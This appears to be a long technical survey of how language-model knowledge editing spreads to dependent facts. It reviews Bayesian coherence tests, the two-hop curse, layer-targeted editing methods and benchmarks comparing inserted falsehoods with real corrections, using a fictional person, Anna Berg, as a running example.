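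The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model that counts sentences in the same corpus. Every possible answer starts with a count of 1, and each sentence adds 1 to the answer it names. An answer's probability is its share of the total. For a dependent fact, the reasoner averages over the possibilities for the fact it depends on:

*P*(occupation) = Σ *P*(occupation | school) × *P*(school)

Suppose Berg lives in such a world, with only two schools and two occupations. Eight sentences say that she went to the business school and two say the law school, which gives probabilities of 9/12 and 3/12. Across the corpus, business school graduates are auditors with probability 0.8 and lawyers with probability 0.2, while for law school graduates the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. An edit then changes her school to the law school. The reasoner treats the edit as just enough new sentences to raise the probability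 of law school to 0.95, which takes 168 sentences here, since (3 + 168)/(12 + 168) = 0.95.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Went to the law school | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Is an auditor | 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625 | 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135 |
| Is a lawyer | 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375 | 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.865 |

The most likely occupation changes from auditor to lawyer. If the edited language model still gave "lawyer" a probability of 0.375, its error would be 0.49. Hase and colleagues average these errors over many cases and call the result probabilistic coherence, where a lower score is better.

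They made the edits with LoRA at an inner width of 1, taking 40 training steps on the single prompt. These are the results for edits that should have changed a dependent answer:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact, accuracy | 97% | 1% |
| Dependent fact, average error in probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same kind of fact about another subject, accuracy | 91% | 90% |

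A model that kept its old answers would show the same fall in accuracy from 97% to 1%, because the edit changed which answer was right. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. Across all the edits, about half of which only confirmed what was already in the corpus, accuracy on the second fact fell from 93% to 76%.

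Hase and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another. A model that gives the new university a probability of 0.95 after "Grace Stone Coates educated at" should also give "true" a probability of 0.95 after the full sentence followed by "is". On average the two probabilities differed by 0.40 before editing and 0.52 after. The model had learned to produce the sentence without learning to label it true. Three further checks used the rules for "not", "and" and "or". For example, the probability of "not *A*" should be 1 minus that of *A*. The average errors on these checks ranged from 0.21 to 0.34 and hardly changed with editing.

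### How much the 1% shows

The last set of figures is the easiest to discount, because the model was off by 0.40 before anyone edited it. It had never properly connected stating a fact with calling it true, so the edit could not carry over from one to the other. Hase and colleagues say that the model doesn't seem to have learned what the logical words mean, and that a larger one might do better. Their model has 83 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the smaller models in recent editing studies. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to Bayesian updating, though it put the evidence in the prompt and not in the weights.

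The editing method was also minimal and close to ROME: it trained a change of width 1 on one sentence, in the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. Slocum and colleagues' results with varied documents showed that the narrow width need not be the obstacle. Small models can also improve. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), models were trained further on text they had generated themselves. The models' beliefs became more coherent, and new evidence appeared to spread through those beliefs step by step. The world in that study was even simpler, with a few entities arranged in an order.

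The standard itself poses a less obvious difficulty. In the worked example, the calculation of Berg's occupation uses only her school and leaves out the ten sentences in the corpus that state her occupation directly. This is right within the invented world, because the program drew each person's occupation from the distribution for their school, and the Bayesian model is built with those dependencies. The language model had to learn them from the text, and could predict nearly all of the text by memorising each person's occupation separately. Someone who had read several times that Berg was an auditor, and then learned that she had gone to law school, would conclude that she was an auditor with a law degree, which is wrong by the benchmark's standard. Hase and colleagues' own problem of background beliefs applies here, since the edited model may have been right to keep its answer, given what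 it had reason to believe.

The 1% result therefore shows that a thin edit to a small model doesn't reach facts the model has memorised separately. It is weaker evidence about Berg's age, which follows with certainty from her birth year, or about a guess at whether she has retired, which no text has ever stated.

### The case against editing at all

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, conclude that nobody should rely on editing to correct facts in a language model. They argue that a model is built to continue text plausibly, so if most people write that Los Angeles is the capital of California, the model should write it too. In their view, treating such a system as a store of facts is a mistake that editing encourages. They also argue that editing could not keep up with changing facts, of which they estimate over 100 million are notable, based on the number of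 items in Wikidata. Choosing which facts to edit would introduce its own bias.

That argument concerns keeping a whole model up to date. It has less force against correcting a model after one person's complaint, although a company with a billion users could receive a great many complaints. Two of their other points fit Berg's case better. First, editing assumes that every question should be answered with a fact, but "Which government agency faked the moon landing?" has no correct agency to substitute. "How long did Anna Berg spend in prison?" also has a false premise, which a corrected model has to reject. Second, they warn that an edit to something else can alter little-known facts, which testers are unlikely to check. Correcting a fact about a celebrity could therefore damage what the model has stored about Berg without anyone noticing.

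Pinter and Elhadad cite results from older logical systems, where keeping a set of beliefs consistent after a change can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the set grows. They conclude that editing will at best update consequences approximately and will probably miss the rare ones. But these results concern the worst case, and they can't explain why an edited model would fail at an easy inference, such as working out that someone born in 1971 was nine or ten in the middle of 1981.

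They would rather keep facts in an external store that the model retrieves from, so that a fact can be corrected by editing its entry. They concede that models sometimes repeat outdated facts from their weights instead of using what they retrieve.

### Saying what happened, and what stays fixed

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, think the problem is the form of the request. An edit that gives only a subject, a relation and an object leaves open which of the model's other beliefs to keep fixed when working out the consequences. They call these beliefs the deduction anchor, and everything that follows from the anchor together with the new fact the editing boundary.

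The example of Berg and her brother shows why the anchor matters. Before the correction, the model believes that she was born in 1961, that he was born in 1965, and that she is four years older. The correction changes her birth year to 1971.

- With no anchor, the only old belief that the edit contradicts is 1961. The other two survive, and together they imply that she was born in 1961 after all.
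- With everything in the anchor that doesn't contradict 1971 by itself, both of those beliefs stay fixed, and the same contradiction follows.
- With only her brother's birth year in the anchor, it follows that she is six years younger than he is. The old age gap goes, and the remaining beliefs are consistent.

Liu and colleagues prove that the first two policies fail in general for edits of this kind, and argue that existing benchmarks implicitly assume one or the other. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. In a language model, they expect a contradiction to reduce certainty, because two conflicting answers can't both have a high probability. When they told models that a city was near another city in a different country, the models became less certain which country the first city was in.

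Their remedy is to describe an event. In one of their edits, the musician Toko Yasuda was a professional violinist until 2023, discovered the piano in 2024, took lessons, and is preparing a solo concert for 2025. A reader can tell that her past as a violinist is still true and that her present instrument has changed. They used GPT-3.5 to turn 15,157 single-fact edits into such descriptions, and tested on 500 of them with five questions each. One question in each set, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practises, can't be answered from the description, and the correct response is that the answer is unknown.

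Applying ROME or MEMIT to the events, broken down into triples, barely changed the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the event, the unedited model scored 0.35 on the answerable questions and both methods scored 0.34. The researchers' own method, Self-Edit, has the model write questions about the event, answer them with the event in view, and then train on the results. It scored 0.52, compared with 0.74 for putting the event in the prompt. Self-Edit recognised only 32% of the unanswerable questions in the question-answering test.

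For Berg's conviction, an event description is clearly better than "not convicted". It can say that she gave evidence as a witness, was never charged, and went back to her work as an auditor, which rules out the acquittal that a Bayesian would otherwise infer. An event description suits her birth year less well. Yasuda's description reports a change in the world, but no event changed Berg's birth year to 1971, so the description would have to invent one.

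Self-Edit can itself add falsehoods. One of the published training examples for Yasuda is a question about how long she played the violin professionally. The description gives no starting date, so the model should have answered that the length of her career was unknown. Instead it generated "10 years", which was included in the training examples.

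## Whether the fault lies in the model's reasoning or in how the fact was written

Suppose Anna Berg gives up her Swedish citizenship and becomes a Finnish citizen. Someone then fine-tunes a model on the change. The model now answers "Finland" when asked for her country of citizenship, and "Alexander Stubb" when asked for Finland's president. But when asked for the head of state of Anna Berg's country of citizenship, it still answers with the king of Sweden.

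The model may fail because it is bad at combining facts, or at least new ones. If so, an edit should come with training questions that require the new fact together with older knowledge. Alternatively, the model may combine facts well enough, but the edit may have stored this one in a form that the next reasoning step can't use. Then a better way of writing the fact would be enough to correct the beliefs that depend on it, without training questions. That would be much better for someone with a complaint, because nobody can write questions for everything that follows from her citizenship.

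Most of the experiments below make the model answer immediately. Letting it write out the steps often avoids the problem, but doesn't show what is wrong with the stored fact.

### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models facts about fictional characters, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They made 693 such pairs of facts and trained on 30 wordings of each question. For 450 pairs, the training also included the question that joins the two facts ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, which gave the models examples of how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

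All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts, and they could usually combine them when allowed to reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on the 243 pairs. The researchers could also inspect the probabilities that two of the models assigned, and both gave the right city about the same probability as a randomly chosen one. This failure became known as the two-hop curse.

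The researchers tried two repairs, and neither helped. First, they trained the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones. A prompt passes through the layers once, from bottom to top, so the model must identify Hay as Russ's spouse before it can retrieve Hay's birthplace. Separately, they added a term to the loss that rewarded the model for representing Hay while it processed the question.

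The curse weakened when only one of the two facts was new. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model recalled more than 99% of these facts, and it correctly answered about 65% of questions about the real things, such as who created Scala. If it had joined the facts reliably, it should have answered nearly 65% of the questions that required both facts, but it answered only about 20%. Correcting Berg's citizenship creates the same situation, because the model must join one new fact to old ones.

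Balesni and colleagues suspected that the problem was the bridge entity, the person who connects the two facts. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as output, but the combined question requires it to use Hay as the input to another lookup. A representation that works for one may not work for the other. This was a guess in 2024, but it is close to the explanation that now has the most evidence.

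### Hopping too late

Unedited models also fail at two-hop questions, even when they can state both facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined how six models complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They discarded prompts that a model could complete correctly without the song's title or without the word "performer", since it might have got those right by association.

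Researchers copied hidden states into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what each state represented. John Lennon, the bridge, tended to appear in the early layers, at the end of "the performer of Imagine". Yoko Ono, the answer, appeared in later layers, at the end of the whole prompt. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared in a later layer on average when the model got the final answer wrong. The difference was largest in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. There, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average for wrong answers and 8.9 for right ones.

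Biran and colleagues concluded that a model can find the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs next. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the computation from there. This repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. However, they counted a repair whenever any pair of layers produced the right answer, so these figures are upper limits.

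He and colleagues found the same dependence on depth when they edited GPT-J with ROME. After edits in layer 5, the model scored 28.3% when the edited fact came first in the chain and 3.9% when it came second. After edits in layer 20, the scores were 3.3% and 10.0%. Someone who corrects Berg's citizenship can't know where in the chain that fact will come in future questions.

They identified two further problems. First, edits in deeper layers depend more on wording. The key for a subject changes with the words before the name, and the cosine similarity between the keys from an original prompt and a reworded one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Second, the model can give the new object instead of the answer to the combined question, such as "Finland" when someone asks for Finland's president. The intermediate answer, or bridge, blocked 3.2% of otherwise correct answers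 in the unedited model and 29.8% after an edit in layer 5.

Their remedy of copying the fact into six layers made this crowding worse, raising the figure to 55.8%. The remedy helped greatly when the edited fact came second, but lowered accuracy from 28.3% to 23.3% when the edited fact came first. After an edit, the old object was still among the model's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases, which fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit can override the old fact without removing it.

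### Practice for each edit

If a model finds the bridge but doesn't use it, practice might help. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) first divided the failures of unedited models into two kinds. In some, the bridge never reached the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In others it did, but apparently too weakly to trigger the next lookup. For Llama 3 8B, they detected the bridge at the end of the prompt in 67.8% of the cases the model answered correctly, compared with 17.7% for bridges the model could never use in any question.

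CaKE adds practice questions to the training text for each edit. The questions attach a temporary, invented feature to something the model has already learned, so that they don't give away the test answers. In one, Japan is coloured green and the model must name the capital of the green country. It has to work out which country the phrase describes and then use that country to find the answer, as the question about Berg also requires.

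The results seemed to support the case for practice. On a version of MQuAKE, Llama 3 8B answered 57.1% of the chained questions correctly after CaKE, compared with 24.6% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 8.5% after AlphaEdit. The unedited model scored 28.6% on its original facts.

### An editor that has practised

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, give the practice to the editing program. PropMEND builds on MEND, the editor whose second network adjusts a fine-tuning step. MEND trains this network to make the edited model answer paraphrases correctly. PropMEND trains it on questions about the consequences, by minimising

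*L* = −(1/*P*) Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ; *W′*)

where *W′* is the edited model's weights, and *q*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the *P* questions and their answers. The network learned from 3,686 edits in RippleEdits. After that, it could turn a plain statement into a weight change without any practice questions about that statement.

Liu and colleagues also noticed a flaw in the benchmark. For 31.9% of the propagation questions in their test set, the answer appears word for word in the edit itself, so a model can get it right by copying. They separated these questions from the rest and tested Llama 3.2 1B:

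| | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT | 17.0–22.5% | 12.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact placed in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did as well as PropMEND when the model could repeat something from the edit, but didn't help when it couldn't. An average over all the questions would have hidden this difference.

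PropMEND generalized only partly to new kinds of fact. In another test, the researchers added facts about fictional people to the model, such as that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and asked for the currency of his birth country. The edited model answered 64.0% of such questions correctly when the second network had trained on the same entities and relations, but 17.7% in the hardest case, when both were new. The second network seems to have learned particular kinds of inference better than a general way to make facts usable.

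### Training only the parts that combine facts

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, think that practice is too indirect and that the editor should change the parts of the model that carry a fact from one step to the next. Their method, MCircKE, first maps those parts. It runs two prompts of the same form, for example one about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and one about Lionel Messi's, and estimates how much each connection between the model's components contributes to the difference in output. The few thousand connections that contribute most form the "circuit", and LoRA training changes only the weights in it.

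MCircKE trained only on the edited fact, without practice questions, but raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy on MQuAKE's chained questions to 50.4%, compared with 35.0% for CaKE. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 46.2% and 35.4%. Accuracy depended heavily on which weights were trained. In a test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, training the mapped circuit gave 67.7%, training the whole model gave 39.3%, and training only the feed-forward parts gave 26.0%. Training randomly chosen connections, equal in number to those in the circuit, gave 15.1%.

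These results weaken the argument that a model needs practice questions, because the same training text produced very different results depending on which weights it changed. But the map depends on the consequence being tested, because the editor makes it by joining the original facts of a test case into a chained prompt. For Berg, someone would have to choose a consequence, such as the head of state, and map the circuit for that. Zhao and colleagues suggest reusing circuits, which overlap across cases far more than chance would predict, but they haven't yet tested this for editing.

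### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, traced new facts through the models' layers as fine-tuning progressed. They trained the models on biomedical and academic facts that the models could rarely recall beforehand. In one example, the models learned that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets it. The researchers then asked them which drug targets proteins expressed in embryos.

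Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the chained questions. It correctly answered 77.4% of the questions about what two facts had in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. The right answer to those questions was usually one the model had already learned to give.

To test whether the model held the missing information, Dai and colleagues used a technique they call self-patching. While the model processed the chained question, they copied the hidden state of the named entity ("embryo") from one layer into another, then let the model finish its answer. The copy added no outside information because it came from the same model processing the same question. They tried every pair of layers after every pass through the training text.

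Copying between layers rarely helped before the model had memorised a fact. Once the model could recite the fact, copying between certain layers produced the right answer, although the model still failed without it. Further training increased the number of pairs of layers that worked. In some cases the model eventually answered correctly without copying. In others progress stopped because the model already gave the trained answer with near certainty, so the loss was too small to drive further change.

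With the most effective copy, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on chained questions rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. Across six models and both fields, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. Copying in the state of an unrelated fact also raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, to 19.4%, so some of the improvement came from simply disturbing the model, but most of it did not. The model had stored the new facts, but they weren't reaching the middle layers, where it would have used them.

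Dai and colleagues then built this into the training by adding a loss term that pulls the entity's hidden state halfway through the layers towards its state three quarters of the way through. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled on two small Qwen2.5 models and rose by about 20% on two small Llama models, and the models recalled the facts themselves just as well as before. The gain came entirely from changing how the facts were written into the models, but the models still failed most of the chained questions.

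### The average that hid the failure

Shi argues that researchers have been mixing two kinds of question. After the edit to Berg's citizenship, the answer to "Of which country is the auditor who gave evidence at the fraud trial a citizen?" is "Finland", the object that fine-tuning trained the model to output. In the head-of-state question, Finland is only the bridge to the answer, Stubb, which comes from an older fact and appears nowhere in the edit. Shi counts only the second kind as cases of the two-hop curse.

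Among 300 two-hop cases from MQuAKE, 241 had the written object as their answer, and fine-tuned models got 81% to 89% of such questions right. A model could fail all the other 59 questions and still score about 0.80 overall. Qwen2.5-7B's overall scores, 0.71 after plain fine-tuning and 0.75 after CaKE, are therefore weak evidence that practice helped a little or that the problem is largely under control.

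Shi therefore collected 213 questions in which the new object was only the bridge. These are the shares that each model answered correctly:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, same chains with its own facts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CaKE | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Practice questions written by the model | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
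| Dai and colleagues' added loss | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Shi's method, LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

CaKE's practice brought no clear benefit here. According to Shi, its gains on the full benchmark came entirely from questions whose answers were already in the training text. Having the model write its own practice questions, following Gao and colleagues, helped by only a few points. Gao and colleagues reported far larger gains on their own benchmarks, though their best results came from a larger model that could reason in steps. The loss function from Dai and colleagues did worse than plain fine-tuning. This conflicts with their own results, but they used smaller models and facts about unfamiliar subjects, and trained many facts together.

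AlphaEdit nearly matches the unedited models, but all these questions name the subject of an edited fact, and its edits depend on that name.

### What the next step receives

To find where a model uses the bridge, Shi gave unedited models prompts such as "The head of state of the country of citizenship of Anna Berg is". At the last word of the description ("Berg"), Shi replaced the hidden state with one that clearly represented the right country. Shi took the replacement from the same layer of the same model while the model processed the country's name in a neutral sentence of the form "This is about Sweden."

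In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the replacement helped most in layers 2 to 10 and hardly at all in late layers. In another test, Shi blocked the later words of the prompt from using the bridge. Blocking from layer 24 upwards made almost no difference, so the model had finished using the bridge by then. An edit therefore has to make the description of Berg's country represent Finland well before layer 24 and keep it that way until then.

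Plain fine-tuning doesn't bring the hidden state at the end of the description closer to the model's normal state for the new object. Shi measured the relative distance between the two states at layer 24. It was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE, so both edits moved the hidden state slightly further away. After fine-tuning, the hidden state was still closer to the old object than to the new one in about 62% of the questions. The edited models could name the new object, but they mostly still used the old object to find the next fact.

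The strongest evidence comes from replacing that one state. On fill-in versions of the 213 questions, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models had accuracies between 0.21 and 0.28. When Shi replaced the state at the description with the model's normal state for the new object and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 0.54 or 0.55 for every fine-tuning method. Using the state for the old object or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20. The replacement should not have worked if fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to look up the next fact, or if the model had needed practice at looking it up.

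### Writing the fact as the model reads it

Shi's method trains the edit to produce the state that the replacement had supplied. Let *d* be a description such as "the country of citizenship of Anna Berg" and *o* the new object, Finland. Let *h*(*d*) be the edited model's hidden state at the end of the description at layer 24, and *e*(*o*) the original model's state at the same layer for "Finland" in "This is about Finland." The added loss is

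*L*_read = ‖*h*(*d*) − *e*(*o*)‖² / ‖*e*(*o*)‖²

It falls to zero when the description and the country's name produce the same state. A similar term, *L*_keep, holds the descriptions of three other people's countries where they were, so that the edit doesn't make everyone a Finn. The full objective is

*L* = *L*_LM + 3(*L*_read + *L*_keep)

where *L*_LM is the usual fine-tuning loss on the new fact and its paraphrases. The model writes the descriptions itself, and the training text contains no two-hop questions. Nothing in the objective mentions heads of state.

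With this loss, the relative distance at layer 24 fell from 0.70 before the edit to 0.16, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the 213 questions correctly. It used the new facts more successfully than its original ones, for which the figure was 54%. The method also disturbed facts about other subjects less than the other fine-tuning methods did.

Shi checked that the choice of target mattered by changing *e*(*o*) and keeping the rest of the training the same. Pulling the description towards the numbers that make the model output "Finland" gave only 0.22 to 0.23 across the three models. Pulling it towards the numbers that represent "Finland" when the word first enters the model gave 0.25 to 0.27. Balesni and colleagues had tried similar targets without success. They were right about the mismatch between outputting a word and using it, but they pulled the bridge towards the word's input or output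 representation instead of the one the model forms when it processes the word.

The result holds under stricter scoring. In the main scores, an answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in a short output, for either of two forms of the question. When Shi also rejected answers that mentioned the bridge or the old answer, and required the right name in the first clause, the method's score on Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.50, compared with 0.15 for plain fine-tuning and 0.35 for the unedited model. Success also did not depend on repeating the exact descriptions used in training. About three quarters of the questions contained none of them word for word, and the model answered 69% of those correctly.

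On the RippleEdits questions that ask for a further fact about the new object, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.63, compared with 0.31 for CaKE. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.78 on the 213 questions, compared with 0.38 for plain fine-tuning, 0.42 for CaKE and 0.61 for the unedited model. On the test that Balesni and colleagues built from fictional people and real things, Llama 3 8B rose from 0.17 to 0.49. It scored only 0.67 on those questions even when the real thing was named directly.

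The method did less well on the fictional people from Liu and colleagues, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.34, and 0.21 on a harder set. PropMEND scored much higher with a smaller model, reaching 64.0% on familiar entities and relations. Because the models and possibly the scoring differed, these results don't settle which method is better, but they suggest that training on the right kinds of inference can still help.

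### One question through the layers

The question about Anna Berg shows how these findings fit together. After plain fine-tuning on her new citizenship, Qwen2.5-7B receives the prompt "The head of state of the country of citizenship of Anna Berg is".

By about layer 10, the model has formed a hidden state at "Berg" that represents the country the phrase describes. Fine-tuning has hardly changed this state, so it still mostly represents Sweden. Between there and about layer 24, the model uses it at the end of the prompt to look up a head of state, and finds the king of Sweden. Near the output, fine-tuning has made "Finland" a likely word after a question about Berg's country. The model may therefore answer with the king's name or "Finland", but it never looks up the president of Finland.

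Both mistakes occurred in Shi's tests. One edit made the Russian skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, the model answered "Latvia" after plain fine-tuning and "Russian" after CaKE. After both methods, 25% to 56% of the wrong answers were the new object itself, such as "Latvia" here.

With Shi's loss, the state at "Berg" starts moving towards Finland around layer 8 and represents Finland by layer 24. The lookup then starts from the right country, so the model can find Stubb as it would if the prompt had named Finland. In the skater's case, the model answered "Latvian".

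### Where the reasoning still fails

Shi concludes that the model's reasoning is intact and that the fault lies only in how the fact was written. This is a little too strong, because even the unedited models, which knew between 86% and 91% of the second facts, connected the facts in only about half of the chains built from their own knowledge. Shi's edits left 29% to 38% of the questions unanswered.

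Some of these remaining failures may also come from how facts are stored, since models often seem better at stating even facts from ordinary training than at using them. Shi took true facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew and wrote them into the model again with the new loss, adding no information. The tests used second facts and descriptions that were not part of the training. On questions for which the model knew both facts, accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.89, while plain fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 0.57.

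The problem is different when the second fact is also new. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combine facts reliably when the second fact resembles those they have learned to use as a second step, and always fail when it doesn't. In the failures, the lower layers represented the bridge correctly, but the upper layers had learned the second fact only as something to output and couldn't apply it to a bridge the model had worked out itself. Writing the bridge better would not fix these failures. The researchers trained the model to reuse its reasoning layers, which substantially improved the results.

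Training can also help the two steps share a representation. In small artificial settings, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added examples in which the model maps each bridge to itself. This was enough to make models combine facts that they had otherwise learned separately. Without these examples, a model could learn each fact using unrelated features, so the second step could not use the output of the first.

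Where the fault lies depends on which facts are new. In Berg's case, only her citizenship is new. The model can already look up the president of Finland, and the evidence favours faulty writing as the main cause. If an editor also had to teach the model who Finland's new president was, both facts would be new, and writing her citizenship well might not be enough.

### Corrections that the method does not yet cover

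A correction to Berg's birth year is harder to fit into this scheme than a correction to her citizenship. The bridges in Shi's tests are mostly countries, authors and other named things, for which the model has a rich representation. "This is about 1971" may not produce a state from which the model can work out her age or who was prime minister when she was born. Questions with three or more steps are also largely untested, since the main results cover only two-step questions.

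Consequences that are only probable raise another difficulty. A two-hop question has a describable intermediate step and a definite answer, but a guess about whether Berg has retired has neither. None of these studies measured whether a better representation of her age would shift that guess by the right amount.

The largest model in Shi's study has 14 billion weights. Larger models may need less help, and the scores from Yao and colleagues are weak evidence of this. CaKE's lead over LoRA fine-tuning fell from 32.5 points on Llama 3 8B to 13.1 on the 70-billion-weight version, mainly because LoRA did much better on the larger model. But those scores mix the two kinds of question, so the larger model may only have been better at repeating the new object.

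Withdrawing a fact is the hardest case. When an editor changes Berg's citizenship to Finnish, "the country of citizenship of Anna Berg" should stand for Finland. When an editor withdraws the fraud claim, "the crime of which Anna Berg was convicted" should stand for nothing. Shi's loss needs a target to pull the description towards, and the model has no ordinary state for a crime that never happened. An editor could try a sentence such as "This is about no crime" as the target, but nobody in these studies tested whether a model that reads the description that way would reject a question about her prison sentence or just substitute a different crime.

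## Whether tests with invented falsehoods predict how real corrections behave

Researchers wrote false claims into models, such as that James Watt created *WALL-E* and that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. They chose claims that no model would otherwise make, so any sign of them afterwards must come from the edit. A real correction to Anna Berg's record instead fixes a mistake the model already makes, about someone who hardly appears in its training data.

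Correcting a real error should be easier in one respect. An inserted falsehood about a famous person has to overcome the support that the true fact has throughout the model, and in GPT-J, ROME's edits carried over to dependent facts much less well when the subject was popular. But a model may have no stored fact about Berg to correct and may only be guessing.

### Correcting errors and inserting alternatives

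Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) made the oldest direct comparison in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. They edited a small question-answering model on questions such as which team the player Ali Kanaan plays for. In one condition they tried to switch the model's answer to another it had ranked as likely, and in the other they tried to correct a wrong answer. The first kind of edit succeeded 97.4% of the time and the second 94.5%, with nearly the same gap on paraphrases.

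Correcting was therefore harder, but only by three points, and the difference may have had little to do with truth. An answer the model already ranks highly needs only a small increase in probability, whereas the right answer may start with a low one. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that an answer's probability before training explained most of the variation in how well the model adopted it. If prior probability is the explanation, Berg's birth year should be easy to correct, since 1971 is an ordinary year for an auditor to be born.

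Later tests on real errors gave much worse results, mainly because the researchers scored them differently. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a benchmark called QAEdit from ordinary trivia questions and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. They scored the results in two ways. The conventional way feeds the model the right answer piece by piece as it responds, so that one wrong word can't lead it astray, and ignores anything after the length of the right answer. The realistic way lets the model write until it stops, and another model then judges the answer. The same researchers also ran CounterFact, which inserts falsehoods:

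| | CounterFact, conventional | CounterFact, realistic | QAEdit, conventional | QAEdit, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 99.9% | 87.7% | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.2% | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M), Llama 3 8B | 100% | 91.6% | 100% | 56.0% |
| Average of all methods and models | 96.5% | 55.7% | 95.6% | 38.9% |

Realistic scoring lowers the average for inserted falsehoods by 41 points. Corrections of real errors score another 17 points lower, but this doesn't show that correcting is much harder than inserting, because the two benchmarks ask different kinds of question and the order reverses on paraphrases (35.1% for QAEdit and 28.3% for CounterFact). The table does show that a model edited by a method with a published success rate near 100% can still give a wrong answer a third of the time in ordinary use. Two of the six methods often produced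 the right answer and then added something false.

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also confirmed each error before editing. Llama 2 7B had answered 61% of the questions in one popular benchmark correctly before any editing, so a high score afterwards was weak evidence that editing had corrected errors. Their own benchmark contains more than 6,000 verified errors by three models in nine domains, including people. The editing method FT-M corrected about 60% of the errors on two of the models, compared with nearly 100% on the older benchmarks.

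They then asked questions whose answers were up to six steps from the corrected fact. Of the tests here, this one comes closest to measuring whether a real correction spreads. After most editing methods, the models answered fewer questions correctly than before. But putting the correct fact in the prompt helped only slightly, so the models probably lacked some of the other facts or couldn't combine that many. A stricter test would use only questions that the model can answer when the prompt includes the correct fact.

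The models had also answered some of these multi-step questions correctly before the edit, although they had the first fact wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised those answers. For example, a model that gives Berg's birth year as 1961 might still correctly give 1990 as the year she left school, because that date appeared in its training text. The correction then only has to preserve that answer. When a researcher inserts a falsehood, the model can't have memorised its consequences in the same way, because they are false too and no ordinary text states them.

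### Stored errors and claims made up afresh

Two models can make the same false statement for different reasons. One model's training data gave Berg's birth year as 1961 in several places, so its weights now favour that year whenever her name comes up. The other model's training data contained almost nothing about her, so when someone asks for her birth year, it produces one that is plausible for a Swedish auditor called Anna.

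Asking the question repeatedly helps to distinguish a stored error from a guess, but a guess can be stable too, if 1961 is the most likely year for such a person. Rewording the question is a better check. Hase and colleagues found in 2021 that their model gave matching answers to paraphrases 92% of the time when it had the fact right and 61% of the time when it had it wrong. On a second dataset, of facts about people, the figures were 37% and 25%. Huang and colleagues' larger models also got a fact wrong in one form of question and right in another. Many errors therefore seem to be less stable than true beliefs, though an average can't show which errors the model had stored.

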